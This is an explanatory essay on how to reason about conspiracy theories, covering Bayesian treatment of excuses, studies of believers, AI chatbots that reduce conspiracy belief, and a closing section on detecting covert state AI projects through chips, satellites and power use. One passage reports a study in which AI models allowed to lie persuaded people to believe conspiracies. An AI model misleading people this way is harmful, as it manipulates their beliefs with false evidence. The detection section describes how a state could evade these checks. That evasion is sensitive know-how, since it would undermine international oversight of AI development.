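Anyone who suspected the White House that summer had to assume that its officials were lying. This hardly made the suspicion less plausible, because guilty officials would almost certainly have denied involvement. Innocent ones would have denied it too, so the denial was barely evidence either way.

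Suspicion then spread from the burglars to Nixon's campaign staff, his closest aides and finally the president. The circle of suspects widened, as in Keeley's account, but it did so because of new evidence, whereas in the Oklahoma City theory the FBI became a suspect because it had found nothing. Reporters discovered that a cheque meant for Nixon's campaign had ended up in a burglar's bank account. In March 1973 one of the burglars told the judge that witnesses had lied and that the defendants had been under pressure to stay silent. Nixon's former lawyer testified against him. Nixon's own tapes then showed that he had approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI, and he resigned in August 1974.

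Watergate therefore shows that believing a conspiracy theory is not always irrational. It doesn't justify a general distrust of institutions, since the police, the courts, Congress and the newspapers together exposed the plot. We also can't infer from it what proportion of unproven theories are true.

Boudry argues that events usually leave many traces, and that a criminal has to remove each one separately, because wiping away a fingerprint doesn't remove a footprint. A plot involves several people over a period of time, so it should leave even more traces. Watergate and the plot behind the 11 September attacks both left a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Boudry therefore thinks we should be suspicious of a theory about a big plot if its supporters can offer only a few tantalising clues.

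This is good advice for big plots, but the examples don't support it as well as they seem to. Boudry himself acknowledges the selection effect, and Pigden points out that plots often become visible when they start to go wrong. If the guard had missed the tape on the door, the Watergate burglary might have looked much the same to the public as no burglary.

### Suspect as a class, or one at a time?

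In 2010 the philosophers Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides of this debate. In the definitions that Dentith and Tsapos quote, generalists hold that we can judge whether conspiracy theories are rational without considering particular ones, and particularists deny this. Most philosophers who work on the subject are particularists.

M. R. X. Dentith, one of the best-known particularists, argues that we can't judge how good a theory is from its official status alone. David Coady thinks the label "conspiracy theory" causes so much confusion that people should stop using it. Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, complains that generalism tells us "what to think before we've thought about it". Pigden, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, argues that a policy of never believing conspiracy theories would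 be a political disaster, presumably because it would protect every real conspirator.

On the other side, Quassim Cassam accepts that in the neutral sense "we are all conspiracy theorists", since everyone believes in some plots. He criticizes far-fetched theories that spread as political propaganda and whose believers take a lack of evidence as a sign of the plotters' cleverness. Some critics have also proposed policies against conspiracy theories. Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, lists a prominent 2009 article in which the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule suggested that governments might infiltrate groups that promote such theories to weaken their members' beliefs.

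The two sides disagree partly because they define "conspiracy theory" differently. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism* (2025), argue that the disagreement as it stands is merely verbal, and that each side is correct under its own definition. If the term covers every explanation that involves a plot, we have to judge each one separately, but if it covers only the defective ones, they are all suspect by definition. Boudry and Napolitano go further in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* and recommend dropping both labels.

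But it is still an open question whether a theory's general type should affect how we judge it. Noordhof thinks it should, and in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* (2025) identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. Thorpe and Kallestrup also defend a new version of generalism, based on the authority of experts. Other generalists, such as Keith Harris, recommend only an initial scepticism, which good evidence could overcome, towards theories that contradict the authorities. Speakers at the AAP Conference, a meeting of Australasian philosophers, objected in July 2026 that this position is much weaker than generalists make it sound.

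Initial scepticism is a weaker position, but it isn't trivial. It amounts to a low prior, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a prior of 1% to only 17%, but would raise a prior of 20% to 83%.

It is harder to say which type a theory belongs to, because one theory can fit more than one type. The claim that a certain government has a secret weapons laboratory is a theory that the authorities deny, and many such theories are false. It is also a suspicion about a government that may have hidden laboratories before, and such suspicions are right more often. The more specific comparison is usually more informative, as long as there are enough known cases.

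The philosopher Patrick Stokes takes a middle position in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*. He rejects strict generalism, but argues that conspiracy theorising is a social practice with its own history and stock explanations, which can give us reasons to reject some claims. A new theory about a secret ring of Jewish bankers, for example, deserves a very low prior because people have made up so many like it. Stokes also stresses that accusing people of conspiracy is morally risky, because each time believers widen the circle of alleged liars, they accuse more people, most of whom may be innocent.

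### Beliefs that no evidence can change

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, defines a conspiracy theory as a way of holding a belief. A person's belief in a conspiracy, *C*, counts as a conspiracy theory if

*P*(*C* | *E*) = *P*(*C*)

for any contrary evidence, *E*, that she might normally come across. In words, the evidence leaves her confidence unchanged, because she assumes that the plotters faked it. Such a belief is self-sealing, or "self-insulated" in Napolitano's terms.

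On this definition, one person can hold a claim as a conspiracy theory while another believes the same claim in an ordinary way. Napolitano imagines someone who thinks that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies are hiding the proof. If she would start to doubt this when acupuncture failed to cure her flu, she doesn't hold it as a conspiracy theory.

Under Bayes' rule, seemingly contrary evidence leaves a belief unchanged only if the believer is already certain or the evidence is equally probable whether or not the belief is true. Nobody can reasonably be certain that a secret plot exists. A single official denial may be equally probable with or without a plot, but Napolitano argues that this can't hold for all possible evidence if the theory is at all specific. For example, if officials demolished the Twin Towers with explosives in 2001, investigators should have found plenty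 of explosive residue. A believer can change the theory to explain why they didn't, but then she should also reconsider how probable it is.

A vaguer theory, such as "people who are hiding the truth were behind the attacks", can fit any evidence. Napolitano objects that it explains very little. But even a vague theory should become less probable when its specific versions fail. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to some kind of inside plot, with 4% for a demolition and 6% for all other inside plots. If the evidence rules out a demolition and is equally probable under all the other possibilities, the probability of an inside plot falls to 6.25%. Someone who moves on to the next version and stays at 10% is ignoring that evidence.

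In *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs* (2022), Duetz rejects Napolitano's definition and defends the ordinary view that conspiracy theories are explanations. Other critics doubt that many believers are as closed-minded as Napolitano describes, and some believers do change their minds when they see specific counterevidence. In *Conspiracy Theories, Resistance to Evidence, and Propaganda* (2025), Napolitano claims only that some beliefs in conspiracies are self-insulated, and argues that conspiracy allegations work as propaganda when they help create and sustain such beliefs.

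Her narrower claim is more useful because it gives us something to look for in how a person argues, whatever the theory is about. Someone could also hold the official account of an event in a self-sealing way.

### What an excuse costs

Every theory sometimes needs an auxiliary hypothesis to explain why expected evidence is missing. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Some astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position.

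Conspiracy theories often need to assume both a conspiracy that caused an event and one that explains why the evidence looks wrong. *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* distinguishes the two. People tend to treat them as a single claim, but a group that carried out an assassination may not have been able to forge an autopsy report as well.

We can work out what the extra assumptions cost. If a theory, *H*, can survive only with the help of three auxiliary hypotheses, the probability that all four are true is

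*P*(*H*) × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃

where each *a* is the probability of one auxiliary hypothesis, given that *H* and the earlier ones are true. Three independent hypotheses at 30% each leave 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the original probability. The table assumes that the missing evidence is just what we would expect if there was no plot.

| Probability of each of three excuses | Share of the original probability left | Result from a 10% prior | Result from a 50% prior |
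|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 7.5% | 42% |
| 60% | 22% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Keeley was right that some excuses are reasonable, and the first row shows why. Plotters would very probably destroy their own memos and deny everything, so assuming that they did makes the theory only slightly less probable. They are much less likely to be able to silence a rival agency, a foreign government and the press as well. Believers who assume all three were silenced may be in the situation described in the third or fourth row.

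One assumption can sometimes explain several gaps. A single archive fire, for example, could account for three missing documents. An assumption also weakens a theory less if there is separate evidence for it, such as a fire brigade's report. Believers can reasonably go on defending a theory in such cases, especially if they had strong evidence for it initially. A theory that starts with a probability of 90% still has a probability of about 20% after three excuses that are each 30% likely.

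It is illegitimate to explain away missing evidence by adding assumptions without becoming less confident in the theory. Someone who was 10% confident, added three unlikely assumptions and is still 10% confident has overestimated the probability by a factor of about 33. It is also illegitimate to count both silence and disclosure as confirmation. A believer who would treat a leaked document as proof of a plot has to become at least slightly less confident when no leak appears. Likewise, if an official confession would make a plot more probable, the other possible official responses must, on average, make it less probable.

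The philosopher Steve Clarke proposed a similar test, based on Imre Lakatos's work on science. Clarke argued that a theory is in trouble when its supporters keep revising it to save it from new evidence. Basham objected that nobody can say exactly when such a theory has become hopeless. That is true, but we don't need an exact moment if we reason with probabilities. Each revision of this kind lowers our confidence in the theory, and we can stop investigating when the remaining chance that it is true no longer justifies the effort.

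The percentages are still guesses, and a believer may think the FBI would cover up a bombing 90% of the time. Writing the numbers down won't settle that disagreement, but it shows both sides which assumption to investigate.

### Official accounts need excuses too

Defenders of conspiracy theories correctly object that official accounts also rely on auxiliary hypotheses. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the FBI searched for a second suspect described by witnesses but never found him. It eventually concluded that an employee at the truck rental shop had described an innocent soldier who came in the day after McVeigh rented the truck. The official account also requires that the early reports of a warning were mistaken, and that McVeigh was careless enough to drive without number plates.

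Both theories should lose probability for the unlikely things they require. Suppose the chance that the employee mixed up two customers is 50%, the chance that the early reports were wrong is 80%, and the chance that a bomber would be so careless is 30%. Together these leave the official account with 12% of its original probability. If the rival theory needs the FBI, the press and every ATF employee to have stayed silent, and each of these three silences has a 30% chance, it keeps 2.7%. These assumptions therefore favour the official account by a little more than four to one, before we consider how probable each account was to start with.

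The excuses also differ in how easy they are to check. The soldier was a real person, and investigators could compare him with the sketch and find out when he had visited the shop. It is much harder to test the claim that everyone who might have exposed the ATF chose not to.

Sometimes the official account is the worse one. Before the invasion of Iraq, the official account itself alleged a conspiracy, and analysts protected it by attributing contrary evidence to Iraqi deception. *Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) argues that generalists focus too much on theories from outside powerful institutions and should pay more attention to those the institutions promote. Plotters can also fake authority, as the Soviet biological weapons program did by posing as a civilian enterprise. For reasons like this, *Contrarianism, Conspiracy Theories, and Epistemic Forgeries* (2025) concludes that we should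 judge official explanations case by case too.

Official and unofficial accounts still don't always deserve equal initial trust. An account deserves more trust if several independent groups with access to the evidence have checked it and would have gained by proving it wrong. The American government's case in Oklahoma City faced hostile checking from the start, because journalists, defence lawyers and rival politicians had good reasons to look for flaws in it. The Soviet government's official story about tainted meat in Sverdlovsk escaped such checking at first, because the authorities confiscated the hospital records and nobody inside the country could publicly challenge it.

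## Why do people keep believing in hidden plots when the evidence fails?

Experiments since 2024 suggest that many people who believe conspiracy theories change their minds when someone answers their particular reasons for believing. Many psychologists used to think that evidence could do little to persuade believers, because they held on to these theories to satisfy needs such as feeling secure or in control. Some believers who don't change their minds may be reasoning consistently from a deep distrust of whoever supplies the evidence.

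### Do believers accept contradictory plots?

In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 people about Princess Diana's death in a 1997 car crash. People who agreed more strongly that she was murdered also tended to agree more strongly that she had faked her own death. In a second study of 102 people, those who agreed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound also tended to agree more strongly that he was still alive. The correlation was weak, about 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A general belief that the authorities were covering something up accounted for the link.

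Belief in the murder and belief in the faked death can be correlated even if nobody believes both. Many writers concluded from the correlation that conspiracy believers don't mind contradicting themselves. Suppose 80 people out of 100 accept the official account and rate both theories 1 out of 5. Ten doubters rate the murder 5 and the faked death 2, and another ten rate them 4 and 3. Nobody agrees with both theories, and the doubters who rate the murder higher rate the faked death lower. Yet the correlation across all 100 people is 0.87, because most of them reject both.

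Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, with four studies of 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Participants rated pairs of contradictory theories and said whether they believed the official account.

| Participants | Correlation between contradictory theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| Those who believed the official account | 0.43 |
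| Those who rejected it | −0.13 |
| Those who rejected it, dead-or-alive cases only | −0.25 |

Among people who doubted that Hitler killed himself, for example, those who thought he had escaped to Argentina were less likely to think that the Russians had killed him. In one exception, Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change tended to agree both that it isn't happening and that it is happening without human influence (0.33).

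*Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, a later reanalysis of eight studies with 8,590 participants, used a different test, which Cruz, Miani and Lewandowsky explain in *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Are More Often Incoherent*. Two theories that can't both be true can still both be false, so their probabilities can add up to less than 100% but not more. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that Diana was murdered and a 50% chance that she faked her death is 30 points over the limit. By this standard, about 40% of people with a strong general tendency to believe in plots endorsed at least one incompatible pair.

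Believers and sceptics would differ somewhat on this test however well they reasoned, because someone who gives every plot a low probability can't reach a total above 100%. Still, 40% is a lot. The two analyses are compatible because doubters generally choose between rival plots, but a sizeable minority of strong believers accept more of them than can be true.

A person can reasonably raise the probability of two incompatible theories at once. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, defends believers by arguing that distrust of the authorities can connect the two beliefs. Someone who learns that officials lied about Diana's death might reasonably raise the probability that she was murdered from 10% to 30% and the probability that her death was faked from 1% to 3%.

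### Seeing patterns and intentions

Another explanation is that believers see order in random events. In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) reported that people reminded of lacking control saw more images in visual noise and suspected more plots in ambiguous stories. But van Elk and Lodder (2018) tried several ways of lowering people's sense of control and found that people did not see more illusory patterns.

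The evidence that believers generally see more patterns is also mixed. Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit (2015) found in three studies that people who believed in conspiracy theories were no more likely than others to deny that a string of symbols was random. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2018) did find that belief in conspiracy theories was linked to seeing patterns in random coin tosses and in Jackson Pollock's chaotic paintings.

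Brotherton and French (2015) gave people sentences about actions that could have been deliberate or accidental. Those who more often chose "deliberate" also tended to believe more conspiracy theories. This correlation doesn't show that a habit of seeing intentions causes the beliefs.

A habit of seeing plans behind unplanned events would make a person's impression of a plan weaker evidence that one exists. If someone sees a plan behind 90% of events that somebody planned and 50% of those that nobody did, his impression has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, which would raise a prior of 10% to about 17%.

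### How a consistent believer can stay put

A believer can follow the rules of probability and still hardly move, as Poth and Dolega (2022) show in *Bayesian Belief Protection*. One of their examples is someone who believes that Diana is alive and then sees footage of her funeral. Call this belief *h*, and call the assumption that the media are reliable *a*. The footage implies that *h* and *a* can't both be true, but not which of them is false. The probability of *h* afterwards is

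*P*(*h* | footage) = *P*(*h*) × [1 − *P*(*a* | *h*)] / [1 − *P*(*a* | *h*)*P*(*h*)]

The table applies this to three viewers, assuming each would give the media a 90% chance of being reliable if Diana is dead.

| Viewer | Diana is alive, before | Media are reliable if she is alive | Diana is alive, after | Overall trust in the media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful believer | 90% | 30% | 86% | Falls from 36% to 12% |
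| Trusting believer | 90% | 90% | 47% | Falls from 90% to 47% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 30% | 7% | Stays at about 84% |

The footage cuts the trusting believer's confidence almost in half, but the distrustful believer mostly blames the media. She is now certain that if Diana is alive, the media are unreliable, so *P*(*a* | *h*) is 0. Under the formula, more footage from the same media will not change her confidence.

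This result depends on assuming that unreliable media would certainly produce such footage. If they could fake a public funeral convincingly only 20% of the time, the footage would lower her confidence from 90% to 56%. To stay near 90%, she has to believe both that the media are dishonest and that this kind of fraud is easy.

Poth and Dolega therefore don't think resisting contrary evidence is always irrational. They look for the fault in how a belief develops over time. Later evidence confirmed the cover-up that some people suspected after Watergate, but other believers keep adding assumptions that nothing confirms and never reach a stable account.

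The model shows that stubborn belief can be consistent, but not that most believers reason this way. It also suggests that repeating the official account will do little to persuade someone who distrusts officials. It would be better to address that person's own reasons with evidence that doesn't depend on officials.

### Conversations with an AI model

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested such an approach. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory and answered each person's reasons in a conversation of about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred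 cats or dogs.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (1.15 standard deviations). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more (0.79 standard deviations). More than a quarter of the treatment group in the first experiment finished below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect hadn't faded when the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months. The conversations helped least when the theory was extremely important to someone's view of the world, but even then belief fell by about 6 points.

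A few participants, 1.2%, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments in mind control. Their belief didn't fall significantly; the estimate was a rise of 6.5 points, with a margin of error from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The difference from the other theories was statistically significant, but with so few people this is weak evidence that the method spares true beliefs. A better reason to expect it to spare them is that a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the model as true.

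In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data, with 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The average reduction was still about 20%. The figures in the previous two paragraphs come from the original analysis, so the details may change slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. These replications matter because much of the other supporting research involves members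 of the original team.

### Why the conversations work

People might have changed their minds because the AI seemed neutral, because it was polite, or because it wore them down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people, removing one possible cause at a time. The conversations still changed people's minds when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the AI's answers. A single tailored message also worked. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

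*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with 955 people, the dialogues reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human. AI's advantage therefore seems to be that it can produce relevant evidence about almost any theory, which few people can do.

Strong commitment doesn't necessarily prevent change either. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and found that those with the strongest beliefs changed most.

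These theories were mostly old, so the AI could draw on years of investigation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of two shootings: the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Both times, belief fell about 7 points more than in a control group, an effect of just under 0.4 standard deviations. It also fell about 6 points more than among people who read a list of known facts.

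Hardly anything was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI used fewer facts and urged caution more. In one conversation it distinguished "the absence of complete transparency" from a deliberate cover-up. This is good advice about hidden actors in general, because whether or not there was a plot, investigators know little in the first days. But the drop in belief doesn't show that participants became more accurate, since nobody yet had the evidence to rule out every plot.

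The conversations had mixed effects on later beliefs. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, people who had talked to the AI about it had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people. The conversations in the Kirk experiment had no significant effect on later suspicions about a mass shooting at a Michigan church.

### The same method can spread false beliefs

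A persuasive AI can also make people believe in plots. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The researchers told AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and allowed the models to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

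Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the damage. So people do respond to what looks like good evidence, but they can't always tell whether it is true, which means a conversation that changes someone's mind is useful only if its claims are accurate.

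### Checking your own suspicions

Someone who suspects a hidden actor can start by writing down a probability for each version of her theory. If she gives 60% to a secret laboratory belonging to the army and 60% to it belonging to a private company instead, she is treating two incompatible theories as both probably true, which is the mistake *Still Very Much Dead and Alive* describes. Each version may seem convincing when she considers it alone.

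She should also ask why she distrusts a source. Catching a newspaper lying about something else is a good reason to trust it less. But the distrustful believer in Diana's survival lowered her trust from 36% to 12% only because the media contradicted her. If she cites the media's dishonesty as a new reason to think Diana is alive, she is counting evidence against her belief as evidence for it.

Feeling well informed is not a safe guide, as the participants who praised the misleading AI show. She would do better to check the two or three facts that most convinced her against a source independent of the original. She should be especially careful if giving up the suspicion would change her view of the world, because such people changed their minds least in the 2024 experiments. An analyst who has spent years warning about a secret weapon is in a similar position, and could ask a colleague with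 no stake in the matter to review the evidence.

### Dismissing a claim because of how it sounds

People can also be too quick to reject claims about hidden plots. American activists suspected for years that the government was infiltrating and undermining their movements. As *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts, the FBI was doing that in a program called COINTELPRO. The public found out after activists stole documents from an FBI office and gave them to the press.

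Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it less in two experiments reported in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016). In the first, 150 people judged a list of claims and rated them just as likely when they were labelled "conspiracy theories" as when they were labelled "ideas". In the second, 802 people read an invented news story about political corruption, and calling the allegations a conspiracy theory again made no difference. Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2022) found evidence of the reverse effect, in which people apply the label to claims they already disbelieve.

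These results concern what ordinary readers believe. The label may still discourage a journalist from pursuing a story, or an official from ordering an investigation, because they have reputations to protect.

Researchers can also be too ready to believe bad things about conspiracy theorists. The claim that believers think Diana is both dead and alive spread widely in the press and in academic writing. Reason's *This Just In* quotes van Prooijen telling a conference: "It's a cool finding. There's just one problem: It's not true." His own data support the narrower claim that some individuals endorsed contradictory theories. But for about a decade, many scholars repeated the result without asking whether it came from participants who rejected both theories.

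A claim can reasonably be given a low prior because most claims like it have been false, but that reason should count only once. If someone gives a rumoured plot a 5% probability and then sees a leaked document with a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability should rise to 51%. If he gives the document a ratio of only 2 because the story "sounds like a conspiracy theory", he will reach only about 10%, because he has counted the same doubt twice.

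## What traces would a covert AI project leave?

A state that secretly tried to build the world's most powerful AI system would need a huge number of specialised chips, electricity and cooling equipment to run them, buildings to house them, and researchers to direct the work. Other states can look for each of these. They would have a good chance of noticing a project as large as those of the leading AI companies, but could easily miss a small one.

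Researchers often measure the size of such projects in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia. With the equipment around it, an H100 uses about a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a site of 1,000 megawatts uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, so 10 megawatts would supply about 10,000. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.)

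| Input | Who outside the state could see it | How well they could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, exporters, foreign customs officers | Well when the maker sells them, poorly after they change hands |
| Buildings and cooling | Anyone who buys satellite images | Well at large sites that nobody has hidden, poorly at small ones |
| Electricity | Foreigners see power lines and substations, but not the meters | Poorly without the power company's help |
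| Researchers | Former colleagues, recruiters, spies | People are visible, but their work mostly isn't |

A government can tell its own power company, planning office and newspapers to keep quiet about a covert AI project. It has no such control over foreign chip makers or satellites, so those are more useful sources of evidence for a rival.

### Counting the world's chips

Chips are the easiest input to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think a secret factory for such chips isn't feasible today. A covert project would therefore have to get its chips from a factory that other states already know about.

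Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, used Epoch AI's data to ask how much of the world's computing capacity outsiders can account for. Of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million untraced. They take that as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

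As Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), its researchers estimated how many chips each manufacturer had sold and then divided the total among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and what they knew about large data centres. They did not follow the 15.7 million chips to their destinations, so "traced" overstates what they did. The estimates also have wide margins. Google's own chips, for example, amount to somewhere between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range of 1.4 million is larger than the whole amount that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

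The upper limit also works badly for China, the country most people have in mind. Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together without identifying them, so a Chinese state project could use chips from that group without adding to the unexplained remainder. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 9% of the group's total, which doesn't include any smuggled chips.

These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips alone, about a tenth of the 20.2 million. If investigators lose track of the same share of chips every year, the computing power they lose track of grows just as fast.

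We can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, Epoch AI had located the buildings that held only about 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. It had only looked for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the figure doesn't show that owners were hiding the other 85%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put coverage at 46% by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the earlier gap must have been due to the researchers' incomplete search, since data centres hadn't become three times easier to see in five months.

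Epoch AI hears about most data centres from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. A covert project would try to avoid all of these, so neither percentage is the probability of detecting a covert site.

### What satellites can see

Once Epoch AI's researchers know roughly where a data centre is, they search satellite images for a large building with cooling equipment with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation around it. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county and recognised buildings like ones they had already seen in Indiana. American analysts had found Syria's reactor in much the same way, after a tip about a region.

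The cooling equipment also shows how much computing a site can do, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. But they once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

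Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site that nobody is hiding. Builders began clearing land in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. In June 2025, blurred colours over the cooling fans showed they were turning, so the first building was probably working. Parked cars helped date the opening of another building in May 2026. By August the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and used 170 megawatts. It still had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

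Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, twice as much as a site that uses H100s, because it uses Huawei's less efficient chips. A state that uses its own chips to avoid foreign suppliers may therefore have to hide a bigger power supply and more cooling.

Smaller sites look more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what happens to the cooling equipment as a site shrinks:

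| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

The largest site in the table would fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is suspicious. But 43% of American commercial buildings have air-conditioning units like those on the smallest site.

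Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts and may miss those below. Their evidence for that boundary is thin, because it comes from one test of a program, written by Joshua Clymer, that tries to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites there were. If there were ten, a program that misses a quarter of all large sites would still find every one about 6% of the time. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the boundary could lie anywhere in that range.

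They admit that the boundary rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Some large sites also don't fit the pattern. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, according to Epoch AI, but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips, which would probably need more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

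Some researchers are more cautious about satellites in general. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing city buildings and lack clear visual signs. It also discusses Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 objection that the number and type of chips are hard to work out from images. According to the study, no camera can see the chips, but satellite images are still useful as an independent check on what companies announce.

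Seeing a building doesn't reveal what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A state might therefore leave a site in plain view and hide only its purpose, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons institutes.

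Nobody had deliberately hidden any of the sites in Clymer's test. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a hidden state site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they list concealment among the questions they haven't investigated enough.

### Electricity, heat and vibration

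Most businesses use less electricity at night, but AI chips can run around the clock. Someone with access to a power company's records could look for a large, steady load, but many innocent operations also have one, such as aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A steady load of only 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers.

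A foreign government seldom has a state's electricity records, and the state can avoid the public grid by generating power at the site. Heat is harder to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites with infrared cameras might identify working data centres by their temperature, which stays within a narrow range all day.

An underground site would hide much of this from above, but building one requires digging, and intelligence services have ways to detect underground construction. Instruments on the ground can also pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, though Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the instruments have to be close to the site. This makes them useful for checking a suspected mountain, but not for searching a whole country.

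Intercepting internet traffic is of limited use for detecting a covert AI project, because the vast amounts of data that chips exchange while training a model together stay inside the building.

Combining satellite images with power records helps because they usually miss a covert project for different reasons, but a state can weaken both by putting the whole site underground with its own generator.

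### Sizing a trade that smugglers try to hide

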